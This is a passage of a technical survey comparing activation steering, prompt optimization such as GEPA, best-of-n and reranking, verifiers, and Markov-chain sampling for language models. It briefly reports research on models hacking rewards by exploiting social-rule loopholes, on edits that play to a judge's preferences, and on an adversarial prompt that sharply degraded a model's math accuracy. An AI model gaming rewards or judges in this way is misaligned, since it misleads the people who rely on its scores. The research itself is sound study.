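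They also point out that the comparison may be unfair, since developers train these models specifically to follow instructions. This isn't a reason to avoid prompting, but it leaves open how steering compares on models without such training.

Macocco and colleagues compared prompting, light fine-tuning and three steering methods, including CAA. They used SmolLM3-3B and three sizes of Qwen3, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, each in base and instruction-tuned versions. To test adding a concept, they chose 60 concepts, such as "carrot" and "lung", and generated 1,000 short texts for each combination of model, method and concept. To test removing one, they used prompts designed to provoke toxic language. A judge model scored the results from 0 to 2, and its ratings mostly agreed with those of human raters on concept and toxicity.

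Prompting and fine-tuning added concepts better than steering did, in both relevance and fluency. When steering succeeded on base models, the outputs were much less fluent and followed the original instruction less well. CAA had the best balance of the three steering methods. On instruction-tuned models, steering toward a concept barely worked, and most outputs were indistinguishable from unsteered ones. Steering also became less effective as the models got larger.

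The ranking reversed for toxicity, where all three steering methods removed more than prompting or fine-tuning did. This is probably because an instruction to be polite competes with a prompt written to provoke insults, while a steering vector pushes in the same direction whatever the prompt contains. Eshraghi and colleagues also found, on two models, that steering half the tokens or fewer reduced toxicity more than a carefully written safety prompt did.

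These results show that the AxBench ranking depends on the task. They do not show that steering is better at removal in general, because Macocco and colleagues tried to remove only toxicity and used simple prompts that an optimizer might improve.

### Separating the concept from everything else

A difference of means captures every systematic difference between the two sets of texts. If the cheerful examples are mostly about holidays, the vector will push the model toward holidays as well as cheerfulness. Matched pairs reduce this problem but rarely remove it.

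Xenos and colleagues tested how topic imbalance affects steering by building training sets for ten AxBench concepts in which about 90 percent of the examples came from one topic. The score of a mean-based steering vector fell from 0.565 to 0.306, and the vector pointed largely along the topic direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.85.

Their remedy, contrastive covariance steering (CCS), uses examples of many concepts at once:

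1. Average the activations for each concept, then average those averages to get a common center.
2. Take the target concept's distance from this center as a first steering vector, δ.
3. For each concept c, compute the scatter matrix S_c, which records how far its examples lie from the center in every direction.
4. Form A = S_target − r × (the average S_c of the other concepts), where r sets how heavily to penalize directions that other concepts also use.
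5. Find the k directions in which A is largest, its leading eigenvectors, and keep only the part of δ that lies along them.

CCS keeps a direction if examples of the target concept vary along it more than examples of the other concepts do. This usually excludes the topic direction, because examples of every concept vary by topic. On the skewed data, CCS scored 0.543, close to the 0.583 achieved by using the true topic labels to delete the topic direction. The cosine similarity with the topic direction fell to 0.07.

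On the main tests, CCS beat six other steering methods on all three models and all four benchmarks. The results for Gemma-2-9B show how it compares with prompting:

| | AxBench (0–2) | Emotion (0–100) | Personality (0–100) | Truthfulness (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.17 | 23.2 | 60.7 | 79.5 |
| Prompting | 1.03 | 76.7 | 70.4 | 71.9 |
| CAA | 0.48 | 78.9 | 77.2 | 84.8 |
| CCS | 0.84 | 89.4 | 82.4 | 92.2 |

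The truthfulness score is the percentage of truthful answers multiplied by the share that are informative, so a model cannot score well by refusing to answer. The emotion and personality scores include only settings at which fluency and relevance stayed above 85 percent.

Prompting remains clearly ahead on AxBench, where the task is to bring up a topic, but it trails even CAA on the other three, possibly because a topic is easier to put into words than a mood or a habit of honesty. However, the comparison is biased toward steering, because Xenos and colleagues tuned the steering settings separately for every concept, while the prompting baseline was a short instruction with nothing to tune. With the same k and r for every concept, CCS still scored 0.70 on AxBench and 88.7 on emotion.

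All three models were instruction-tuned, so these results also qualify the finding that such models resist steering. Even CAA raised Gemma's emotion score from 23 to 79. The two studies steered different parts of the network, and Xenos and colleagues scaled the steering strength to each token and searched for the best value. The resistance that Macocco and colleagues found may therefore come partly from steering in the wrong place or too weakly, but their result still shows that a default setup can fail on a chat model.

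Steering can also last through a conversation. Over 20 turns, CCS kept a joint concept and fluency score of 80 percent and eventually matched a system prompt, while other steering methods drifted. But Macocco and colleagues found that the steering methods best at adding a concept also produced the most similar texts.

### One loop of a prompt optimizer

The prompts in these comparisons were short and written by hand or by a model in one attempt. A prompt optimizer instead tests many prompts to find a good one. One of the best known is GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025). It needs example tasks, a way to score answers, and a budget of rollouts. Each rollout runs the system on one task and scores the result.

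GEPA keeps a pool of prompts, which at first contains only the developer's own. Each loop works as follows:

1. Choose a prompt from the pool.
2. Run the model with it on a small batch of tasks, and keep the full transcripts.
3. Score the answers, and collect any feedback in words, such as a compiler's error message or a list of failed requirements.
4. Give a language model the current prompt, transcripts, scores and feedback. It works out what went wrong and rewrites the prompt.
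5. Run the new prompt on the same batch. If the average score does not improve, discard it.
6. If the score does improve, add the prompt to the pool and score it on a separate validation set.

When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the highest average validation score. If a system calls a model in several stages, such as searching and then answering, each stage has its own prompt, and GEPA rewrites these prompts in turn.

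GEPA chooses prompts this way in step 1 to keep the search from getting stuck. Suppose prompt A solves the first and second of three validation tasks, prompt B solves only the third, and prompt C solves only the first. GEPA drops C because A does at least as well on every task, but keeps B because no other prompt solves the third. It then picks A two-thirds of the time and B one-third, in proportion to how many tasks each leads. A search that always picked the prompt with the highest average score would never develop B.

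Agrawal and colleagues show a typical result for a system that answers questions by searching twice. The starting prompt for the second search was only an instruction to write a query from the question and a summary of the first results. The final prompt is most of a page long and includes an explanation that the first search usually covers only one part of the question and that the second should look for what is missing. For example, if the first document gives the population of a small parish but the question is about the wider region, the query should name the region.

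### Results against reinforcement learning

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that changes the model's weights to favor answers with higher scores. GRPO had 24,000 rollouts per benchmark, while GEPA used 3,936 on average. On Qwen3-8B, the scores were:

| Benchmark | Task | Original prompt | GRPO | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Questions that need several documents | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 |
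| HoVer | Finding evidence for claims | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 |
| PUPA | Delegating tasks without leaking private data | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 |
| IFBench | Following precise instructions | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 |
| LiveBench-Math | Mathematics | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 |
| AIME-2025 | Competition mathematics | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 |
| Average | | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 |

GEPA gained most on the two search tasks, where a written strategy can get the model to do something useful that it was not already doing. GRPO scored higher than GEPA on the competition mathematics benchmark, AIME-2025, where good advice is harder to put into a general instruction. But AIME-2025 has only 30 problems, so the difference is about two problems.

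The comparison between GEPA and GRPO does not isolate the effect of changing prompts instead of weights, because the two methods also use different feedback. GEPA gives its rewriting model transcripts and error messages, while GRPO uses only a numerical score at the end of each rollout. Wahi points out that richer feedback could improve a search whether it changes prompts or weights.

Prompts that GEPA developed on Qwen3-8B also worked unchanged on GPT-4.1 Mini, raising its average score from 53.0 to 62.0. Prompts developed on GPT-4.1 Mini itself raised it to 65.2. Much of the transferred prompts' content must be generally useful advice, because prompts that exploited the quirks of one model would probably not transfer this well.

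Some gains from prompt optimization come partly from better formatting rather than greater ability. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) reports that GEPA raised a DeepSeek model's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, from 85.2 to 90.8 percent. The new prompt required exact values instead of decimals and specified how to write multiple-choice answers, so some answers that had narrowly missed the answer key now matched it. It also asked for only the final answer after the reasoning, which shortened the average output from 1,104 tokens to 727. The improvement is useful if another program has to read the answers.

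### Simpler optimizers, and failures

Later studies question how much of GEPA is necessary. *Simplicity Goes Far* (Chen, 2026) tests a much simpler control. It shows a language model a few random examples of the task, asks for a prompt, scores the prompt on a validation set, and repeats, keeping the best prompt at the end. The model doesn't reflect on mistakes or rewrite earlier prompts, so this is essentially best-of-n applied to prompts instead of answers.

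On GPT-4.1 Mini, the control matched GEPA's average across the same six benchmarks with 55 percent fewer rollouts and cost 32 percent less ($7.70 compared with $11.34). GEPA scored 6 points higher on HotpotQA and was also ahead on LiveBench-Math, while the control did better on instruction following and privacy. On HoVer, the control did poorly with a small budget and needed about as many rollouts as GEPA. The comparison used a single random seed, so small differences are weak evidence.

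A cleaner experiment in the same paper removes one component at a time. StablePrompt, an older optimizer, uses reinforcement learning to train the model that writes the prompts. Chen froze that model and left the rest unchanged. Classification accuracy changed by less than half a point, at about a third of the cost. Training the model improved scores by 2.3 points on open-ended generation and by 1.8 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. On tasks that involve inferring an instruction from examples, the frozen version scored 44.3, compared with 48.7 for the trained one. It caught up when it ran for about three times as long, which suggests that more sampling can replace some of the training.

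*Naive Prompt Optimization* (Chang and Chen, 2026) keeps GEPA's reflection but replaces its pool of candidate prompts with a single prompt, which it revises repeatedly using feedback from a teacher model. It matched or beat GEPA with fewer rollouts, and its advantage grew with stronger teachers, so complex search may mostly compensate for poor reasoning in the model that rewrites the prompts. GRPO still did better on some interactive games.

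The evidence on GEPA's method of choosing prompts is mixed too. In Agrawal and colleagues' own test on four benchmarks, it gained 12.4 points over the original prompt, while always developing the best prompt so far gained 6.1. *GEPA-Curator* (2026) found little difference between the two approaches with a larger model, gpt-oss-120b. Together, these studies suggest that most of the improvement comes from proposing and testing prompts, and that reflection is worth using mainly on tasks that need several steps of reasoning.

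Reinforcement learning can also find behavior that prompt search misses, which is not always an advantage. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) studies whether models exploit loopholes in social rules without being asked to. By Wahi's account, reinforcement learning found more to exploit than methods that don't change the weights, with a 25-fold gap in an example about social media engagement. Wahi warns against generalizing from that figure.

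Prompt optimizers sometimes make a bad prompt worse. *Reflection in the Dark* (2026) started GEPA from a defective prompt on grade-school mathematics. GEPA kept refining that prompt instead of starting over, and accuracy fell from 23.8 to 13.5 percent. Another optimizer, which proposed several explanations for the errors, tested them in parallel and sometimes restarted from scratch, reached 87.6 percent from the same prompt.

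*Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) aimed to make Qwen3-8B endorse people's actions in the same cases as human respondents did. The prompt optimizer GEPA found no prompt better than the original after about 8,000 evaluations. A plausible reason is that the model needed to endorse less in only some cases, so any general instruction to be more critical would fix some answers and spoil others.

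An optimizer can also overfit its examples. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) ran GEPA on two successive groups of command-line tasks. The prompt grew from 5 lines to 103 and then to 195. Most of the added text was lessons named after particular tasks, and the prompt transferred poorly to new tasks.

### How far a single edit can move the output

A steering vector or an optimized prompt affects every later output. A good edit is efficient because the developer finds it once and each later answer needs only one sample. A bad edit also affects every output, as do the side effects of a good one, whereas a selection method makes a new choice for each prompt. In *When Reasoning Narrows the Move* (2026), a GEPA prompt made Qwen3-8B better at tic-tac-toe but cut the number of different games it played in 200 matches against one opponent from 96 to 6. An edit can also lead a model to use vocabulary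 that a judge happens to like.

The size of an edit doesn't reliably predict the size of its effect. Agrawal and colleagues ran GEPA in reverse to find harmless additions to a prompt that would lower GPT-5 Mini's score on AIME-2025. The prompt it found kept the original instructions and added a few facts about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins. Accuracy fell from 76 to 10 percent. The model could still do the mathematics, but in most responses it copied the placeholder "<final answer>" from the formatting instruction instead of filling in a number.

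KL divergence measures how much a prompt changes a model's output distribution better than a count of edited words does. Suppose a model would begin an answer in French with probability 0.001, and the instruction "Reply in French" raises this to 0.99. The change in that first choice alone contributes about 6.8 nats of KL divergence, while five hundred words of background that the model ignores contribute almost none. Wahi notes that limiting a prompt's length therefore doesn't restrict the model's behavior.

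The length of a steering vector also gives no useful bound on the KL divergence it causes, unless one knows how the rest of the network responds to the vector's direction. The KL divergence of a complete answer is the sum of the average divergences at each token, so small shifts add up. In the carrot example, the shorter vector gives a KL divergence of 1.9 over 100 tokens, and the one twice as long gives 51. A vector of any length would give zero if its direction affected no token's logit.

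By contrast, the KL divergence of best-of-n from the base distribution is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, whichever scorer is used. A divergence of 1.9 takes at least 17 draws. Reaching 51 would take more than 10²² draws, which no one would make by accident, whereas a developer can easily double a steering strength.

After an edit, developers can still estimate the divergence by sampling answers from the edited model, provided they can see the token probabilities of both versions. If a hosted model's token probabilities are unavailable, they can instead compare outputs before and after the edit on a separate set of prompts, including some unrelated to the behavior the edit was meant to change.

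## Best-of-n and reranking

Unlike a steering vector or a rewritten prompt, best-of-n has an output distribution that a short formula gives exactly.

### The distribution it returns

Best-of-n draws n outputs independently from the base distribution and returns the one with the highest proxy reward. To find the probability of each result, list all possible outputs from the lowest score to the highest, and suppose that no two have the same score. Let F_i be the total base probability of the first i outputs on the list. The winner is among those i outputs only if all n draws are, which has probability F_i^n. Subtracting the probability that the winner is lower on the list gives the probability of returning output i:

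F_i^n − F_(i−1)^n.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove this formula and derive most of the known properties of best-of-n from it.

As the three-answer example showed, only the order of the scores matters. A quantile u, the share of base outputs that score no higher, can therefore stand in for each score. If every single output is very unlikely, as with long texts, the quantiles of base samples are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The quantile of the best-of-n winner then has density

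n u^(n−1).

For n = 16, half of the winners come from the top 4.2 percent of base outputs.

### Distance from the base, and win rate

The quantile density gives a simple KL divergence from the base distribution. The log of the density is log n + (n − 1) log u, and the average of log u for a winner is −1/n, so the divergence is

log n − (n − 1)/n.

Many papers used this expression as the exact KL divergence of best-of-n for any model. Beirami and colleagues prove that it is only an upper bound. An output with substantial probability covers a range of quantiles, and merging that range into one output can only reduce the divergence.

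The difference can be large. Suppose a model answers yes or no with equal probability, and the scorer prefers yes. Best-of-n can at most double the probability of yes, so the KL divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69. The bound is 1.84 at n = 16 and keeps growing with n. The difference is smaller for best-of-4 in the earlier three-answer example, where the true divergence is 0.52 and the bound is 0.64.

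The formula is accurate when the n draws are unlikely to include repeats. If no output has base probability above δ, the formula exceeds the true value by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. Repeats are very unlikely when the prompt requests a long essay, but likely when it asks a question such as "What is the capital of France?" For such questions, Beirami and colleagues give a better estimate that uses the base probability of the selected answer. Published comparisons that used the formula made best-of-n look slightly worse than it is, because they overstated how far it moves outputs from the base distribution.

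The win rate is the probability that an output of best-of-n scores higher than a fresh base sample, with ties counting as half. It is at most n/(n+1). If we draw n + 1 outputs from the base, give n of them to best-of-n and keep one as the opponent, then without ties each is equally likely to have the highest score, so the opponent wins one time in n + 1. Ties lower the win rate, which for best-of-4 in the three-answer example is 76 percent instead of 80. These comparisons use the proxy reward, and people might judge the outputs differently.

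Best-of-n can make an output at most n times as likely as it was under the base model. To be returned, an output has to appear among the n draws, and the probability of that is at most n times its base probability. This limit holds for any rule that returns one of its candidates, including the voting rules below. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) uses this limit to argue that the error in best-of-n's win rate is at most n times the rate at which the scorer misjudges pairs of base outputs. A developer who knows that rate can therefore bound the error.

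### Why the trade-off is nearly the best possible

The density n u^(n−1) is proportional to exp((n − 1) log u), so best-of-n is exactly a tilted distribution with log u as the reward and λ = n − 1. Gui, Garbacea and Veitch (2024) describe the same connection in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*. They show that, after an order-preserving transformation of the reward, best-of-n is essentially equivalent to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which fine-tunes a model for high reward with a KL penalty.

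The win rate is the average of u, so the method with the highest win rate for a given KL divergence would tilt by u instead of log u. But log u is close to u − 1 when u is near 1, which is where most winners are. The two tilts therefore give nearly the same distribution, as a direct calculation shows:

| n | Win rate | KL divergence of best-of-n | Lowest possible KL divergence at that win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
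| 2 | 0.667 | 0.193 | 0.173 |
| 4 | 0.800 | 0.636 | 0.617 |
| 16 | 0.941 | 1.835 | 1.833 |

These figures assume that each output has a low probability and that the aim is to win comparisons scored by the proxy. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) reviews earlier work and reports that, in experiments, best-of-n often achieves a better trade-off than reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

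The trade-off can be much worse if the size of the reward matters. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) gives an example of three answers with base probabilities 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05 and rewards 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. Best-of-4 has a KL divergence of 0.42, while the tilted distribution reaches the same average reward at 0.21. Best-of-4 moves a lot of probability from the worst answer to the middle one, which adds little reward. Best-of-n only comes close to the best trade-off at n of about 50, when it nearly always finds the top answer.

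For long outputs, best-of-n can be nearly optimal even for the raw reward. Yang and colleagues prove this for a toy model with independent tokens and additive rewards, where best-of-n matches the tilted distribution with KL divergence Δ if n is about e^Δ. Both methods then return texts with nearly the same mix of tokens. In their example, a divergence of 0.11 per token over 10 tokens requires only about 3 draws. At the same rate, 100 tokens would require about 60,000 draws, so best-of-n becomes impractical at the lengths where the theory best supports it.

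A related method, rewind-and-repeat, draws outputs one at a time until a score reaches a fixed threshold. If a share w of base outputs pass, it needs 1/w draws on average and has a win rate of 1 − w/2 and a KL divergence of log(1/w). For an 80 percent win rate, it needs 2.5 draws on average, compared with 4 for best-of-n, but its KL divergence is 0.92 instead of 0.64. It suits tasks where a good score matters more than staying close to the base.

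### Soft best-of-n and Best-of-Poisson

Best-of-n always returns the top candidate, even if its score is only slightly higher than the next one or is obviously too good to be true. Soft best-of-n chooses among the candidates at random instead:

1. Draw n outputs from the base distribution and score them.
2. Give each output i the weight exp(λ r_i), where r_i is its score.
3. Return one output, with probability proportional to its weight.

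If λ is zero, every candidate is equally likely to be chosen, so the method samples from the base distribution. As λ grows, the method approaches ordinary best-of-n. If λ stays fixed and n grows, the output distribution approaches the tilted distribution, because the average weight of the candidates converges to the normalizing constant Z.

With few draws, soft best-of-n shifts the output distribution less than exact tilting does. In the earlier three-answer example with λ = 1, soft best-of-4 returns the best answer with probability 0.22, compared with 0.34 under exact tilting. About two-thirds of the time, the four draws don't include that answer.

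For rewards between 0 and 1, *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* proves that the KL divergence of the tilted distribution from soft best-of-n is at most

sinh²(λ/2) / n.

Guaranteeing a divergence of at most 0.01 takes 28 draws at λ = 1, about 3,700 at λ = 5, and about 550,000 at λ = 10. Many models and rewards need fewer draws than this worst case, but in general the error cannot shrink faster than 1/n. Soft best-of-n therefore approximates gentle tilting much better than strong tilting, which it approximates poorly. The quality of the approximation also depends on the scale of the scores, since doubling every score has the same effect as doubling λ.

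Best-of-Poisson, which Khalaf and colleagues introduced, makes the number of draws random instead:

1. Draw a whole number k from a Poisson distribution with mean μ.
2. Run best-of-n with n = k + 1, so that there is always at least one candidate.

The average number of draws is μ + 1, and μ does not have to be a whole number. A developer can therefore choose a setting between the base model and best-of-2. The probability that every draw has a quantile below u is u e^(−μ(1−u)), and differentiating this gives the density of the winner:

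(μu + 1) e^(μ(u−1)).

Tilting by the quantile would produce exactly the factor e^(μu), and the factor μu + 1 changes the result only slightly. Khalaf and colleagues compared Best-of-Poisson numerically with the tilted distribution that has the same average reward. Best-of-Poisson's KL divergence from the base was at most 0.007 higher than the tilted distribution's, while for ordinary best-of-n the gap reaches about 0.02.

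This result assumes that the rewards are uniformly distributed, which amounts to using quantiles as rewards. Best-of-Poisson still depends only on the order of the scores, so it has the same weakness as best-of-n if one rare answer has a far higher reward than all the others. Soft best-of-n uses the size of such differences, but needs enough draws to include the rare answer.

### Reranking without a reward model

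Some selection rules need only the candidates and the model that generated them. They rely on an assumption about how that model makes mistakes instead of a reward model's scores.

Majority voting, or self-consistency, extracts the final answer from each candidate and returns the most common one. It works if the model's errors are scattered over many answers. Suppose the right answer has probability 0.3. If ten wrong answers have probability 0.07 each, a vote over many samples almost always finds the right one. If a single wrong answer has probability 0.4, the vote almost always returns that answer, and the user would do better with a single sample.

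Voting therefore works poorly on problems that the model rarely solves. *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) compares a voting rule with returning the highest-scoring candidate. When the right answer appeared only once among the candidates, voting was correct 5 percent of the time and top-score selection was correct 15 percent of the time. When it appeared twice, the figures were 14 and 27 percent. When it appeared three or more times, voting was more accurate by 8 percentage points.

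Weighted voting combines the two approaches by adding up the scores of all candidates that give the same answer. Three candidates that share an answer and score 0.4 each total 1.2, so they beat a lone candidate that scores 0.9. As n grows, the method picks the answer whose base probability multiplied by its average score is highest. A single overrated candidate has little influence, but the method still fails if the scorer consistently overrates a common mistake.

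Majority voting requires answers that can match exactly. Two correct programs or essays rarely have the same text, and Shyamal, Ekbote and colleagues (2026) note in *SCATR* that simple voting does not suit open-ended tasks. Minimum Bayes risk selection extends voting to such tasks by returning the candidate with the smallest average distance to the others. If the distance is 0 for identical answers and 1 for different ones, this is the same as majority voting.

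For open-ended text, *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) measures the distance between two texts as 1 minus the cosine similarity of their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. It penalizes each candidate's reward by the candidate's average distance from the others, which favors candidates that are both highly rated and typical. Selecting by average distance alone assumes that good outputs resemble each other more than bad ones do, so it can pass over an unusually good answer in favor of an ordinary one, or choose a mistake that most candidates share.

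Likelihood and confidence scores are calculated for each candidate separately. The simplest method picks the candidate with the highest probability under the base model, but this favors short answers because every additional token lowers the total probability. Confidence scores avoid this by averaging over tokens. Shyamal and colleagues describe one that takes the k most likely tokens at each position and averages the negative logs of their probabilities. A high value means the model strongly preferred one token. With k = 2, an even split scores 0.69, while probabilities of 0.99 and 0.005 score about 2.7.

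Selecting by these scores relies on a model being less confident when it is wrong. Shyamal and colleagues found that the scores often did little better than choosing a candidate at random, probably because models can be confident in wrong answers and unsure of right ones.

Their alternative, SCATR, trains a very small network to predict whether an answer is correct from the model's activations at the last token. Training typically requires candidate answers to a few hundred problems, with each answer labeled right or wrong. With 16 candidates per problem, SCATR beat the best confidence score by up to 9 percentage points in mathematics and 6 in coding. Selecting among answers from GPT-OSS-20B, it reached 93.2 percent on the coding benchmark HumanEval, compared with 89.8 percent for a 1.5-billion-parameter reward model. A model's activations thus contain information about correctness that isn't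 apparent from its token probabilities, but extracting it requires labeled examples and access to the activations.

### Finding a right answer and recognizing it

A selection method can fail because no candidate is right or because it returns a wrong candidate when a right one is available. The first kind of failure is usually measured with pass@k, the share of tasks on which at least one of k candidates is correct. *LLM-as-an-Improver* (2026) separates this from verifier-based selection, which is meant to turn the available candidates into correct final answers. If each draw has a 5 percent chance of being right, 16 independent draws include a right answer 56 percent of the time, but the extra draws help only if the selector can pick out that answer.

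The gap is large even for strong models. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) tested selection among five attempts by GPT-5.5 at each task in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of long command-line tasks. They also tested selection among three attempts, one from each of three models, at each bug in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs.

| | Average single attempt | Selected attempt | At least one success |
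|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 83.1% | 86.5% | 92.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 76.1% | 78.2% | 84.4% |

Selection achieved 38 percent of the possible gain on the first benchmark and 25 percent on the second, partly because a language model asked to grade two attempts often gives them the same grade. On Terminal-Bench, this happened in 27 percent of comparisons. Kwok and colleagues removed these ties by averaging all possible grades, weighted by the probability the grader assigns to each, instead of using only the most likely grade.

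Averaging repeated gradings also raised the accuracy of pairwise comparisons, from 74.7 percent with one grading to 77.5 percent with sixteen. Averaging reduces random errors but not a bias shared by every grading, so the gains shrink as the number of gradings grows.

Another approach is to check the work directly instead of grading a record of it. In *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026), one language model lists the requirements of a task without seeing the candidate's account of what it did. Other models propose and run checks on the files the candidate produced, then review the evidence. A fixed program turns the results into a verdict, and a failed or missing check never counts as a pass.

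With five attempts at each of 89 Terminal-Bench 2.1 tasks, at least one attempt succeeded on 86. All five succeeded on 50 of these, so the choice among attempts mattered on only 36. The checking method got 30 of the 36 right, while grading with the same underlying model got 24. The best published version of the grading method, which uses a different model, got about 28. Sun and colleagues count a task as correct if a successful attempt is tied for first place, so a system that had to return a single attempt might do slightly worse.

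A selector can be smaller than the models it judges. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter verifier on annotated failures. By choosing among several attempts, the verifier reached 90.2 percent on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and 78.0 percent on SWE-bench Verified. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much larger model, reached 84.3 and 75.8 percent when selecting from the same attempts.

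The gap can be much wider for smaller models and harder problems. In the geometry study, at least one of 16 candidates was right on 68.9 percent of a difficult problem set, but voting returned a right answer on only 38.0 percent. Going from 8 to 16 candidates widened the gap from 22 to 31 percentage points.

*Fewer Bits, More Tries* (2026) breaks down the loss in programming tasks more finely. It samples up to 500 programs per task from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and runs them on model-written tests. One program is then chosen with CodeT, a form of voting based on what programs do rather than how they are written, which favors large groups of programs that pass the same tests.

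| | CodeT | Best possible choice using the same test results | At least one correct program |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP+ | 77.5% | 84.2% | 90.7% |
| HumanEval+ | 84.1% | 88.5% | 93.9% |
| LiveCodeBench | 26.3% | 34.0% | 42.9% |
| BigCodeBench | 54.7% | 61.7% | 80.3% |

The difference between the first two columns comes from the selection rule, and the difference between the last two comes from the tests. On BigCodeBench, correct and incorrect programs often behave identically on the generated tests, so better tests would help far more than a better rule. On LiveCodeBench, the model wrote no correct program for 57 percent of tasks, so no selection method could have solved them.

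Selection relies on the assumption that recognizing a right answer is easier than producing one. This is plausible for a program that can be run or a proof that can be checked, but less so for a fact. A model that does not know when a treaty was signed may not recognize the right date either. *The Future of Facts* (2026) cites an evaluation in which Qwen-2 was no better at verifying answers than producing them on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions. The paper does not conclude that verification is never easier for facts.

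## Markov chain and particle sampling

If a candidate opens well and then makes a mistake, best-of-n discards the good opening along with the mistake. Markov chain and particle methods keep part of an answer and regenerate or extend the rest. They also aim at a distribution fixed in advance, whereas best-of-n moves further from the base model as n increases.

### Revising one answer at a time

Metropolis-Hastings is a general sampling algorithm that physicists introduced in 1953. Faria and Smith (2025), in *Sample, Don't Search*, apply it to language models in a method called QAlign, which targets the tilted distribution:

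1. Draw a complete answer from the base model.
2. Pick a position in the answer at random, with every token equally likely.
3. Keep the text before that position, and let the base model write a new ending.
4. Score the new answer with a reward model. Accept it with probability min(1, exp(λ(r_new − r_old)) × L_old/L_new), where r is the reward and L is the length in tokens. Otherwise keep the old answer and count it again.
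5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times.

Suppose λ = 1, the current answer has 200 tokens and a reward of 1, and the new answer has 250 tokens. If the new answer's reward is 0.5, the chain accepts it with probability 0.61 × 0.8 = 0.49. If its reward is 1.5, the chain always accepts it.

The acceptance rule keeps traffic balanced. Once the chain's answers follow the target distribution t, moves from any answer x to any other answer y are as frequent as moves from y to x, so the distribution stays the same. The general rule that achieves this accepts y with probability

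min(1, t(y) q(x|y) / [t(x) q(y|x)]),

where q(y|x) is the probability of proposing y when the current answer is x. The tilted distribution is p(y) exp(λ r(y)) / Z, and Z appears in both t(y) and t(x), so it cancels.

The base probabilities cancel too. Because x and y share an opening, p(y)/p(x) is the ratio of the probabilities of their endings. The base model proposes endings with those same probabilities, so the ratio of the q terms contains the inverse of this ratio. The length ratio remains because the chance of picking a given position is one divided by the length. QAlign therefore needs neither Z nor the token probabilities, and it can run through a text interface that lets the user supply the start of an answer.

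With enough steps, the chain converges to the tilted distribution from any starting answer, but this guarantee doesn't include a bound on the number of steps needed. Successive answers share their openings, so a thousand steps contain less information than a thousand independent draws. A large λ reduces the information further, because the chain then rejects almost every proposed answer with a lower reward and stays where it is. Faria and Smith chose λ so that the chain accepted about half of its proposals.

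### Sampling instead of maximizing

Faria and Smith argue that extra compute improves QAlign's approximation to a target with a fixed λ, whereas best-of-n behaves roughly like a tilt whose λ grows with n, the number of draws. If rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, this λ is approximately √(2 log n)/σ, so going from 16 draws to 1,024 raises it by about 58 percent. With more draws, best-of-n therefore relies more heavily on a reward model that may be wrong.

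Their experiments fit this argument. On grade-school mathematics, with a reward model trained for the task and up to 4,096 solutions per problem, best-of-n was ahead for a while, but its error rate eventually began to rise. QAlign's error rate kept falling. With a general-purpose reward model, best-of-n reached its turning point sooner. The results for that reward model, with 1,024 samples from an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model, were:

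| | Best-of-n | Majority vote | Weighted vote | QAlign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 31.6 | 49.4 | 53.0 | 58.0 |
| GSM8K | 74.3 | 86.3 | 85.2 | 87.8 |
| TruthfulQA | 45.3 | 43.7 | 46.1 | 51.5 |
| MMLU-Redux | 57.1 | 59.4 | 62.2 | 62.5 |
| IFEval | 59.3 | 72.6 | 49.5 | 75.4 |
| Average | 53.5 | 62.3 | 59.2 | 67.1 |

QAlign averages 13.6 points more than best-of-n, but sampling from a better distribution explains only part of this gap, because QAlign also selects among its samples. It returns the most common final answer in the chain or, for open-ended text, the answer that shares the most words with the others. A majority vote with no reward model already beats best-of-n by 8.8 points.

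Weighted voting is a fairer comparison. With weights of exp(λ r), it approximates a vote under the same tilted distribution. But it draws every sample independently, so it can't generate more text near the promising answers it finds. QAlign leads it by 7.9 points on average, but much of that lead comes from IFEval, a test of following precise instructions. On the other four benchmarks, the lead averages 3.3 points. The experiments are therefore strong evidence against maximizing a weak reward, but weaker evidence for using a chain instead of reweighting independent samples.

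### Why a power distribution is not low temperature

A chain can also run without a reward model. Karan and Du sample from the power distribution, p(y)^α / Z with α above 1, which favors answers that are already likely under the base model. This should help if correct reasoning tends to be more probable than incorrect reasoning.

Lowering the temperature also favors likely text, but it can push the output in the opposite direction. Suppose the first token of an answer is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4. A leads to three equally likely continuations, so each complete answer that starts with A has probability 0.2. B leads to only one continuation, so its complete answer has probability 0.4. With α = 2, the two methods give:

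| First token | Base | Low temperature | Power distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.43 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.57 |

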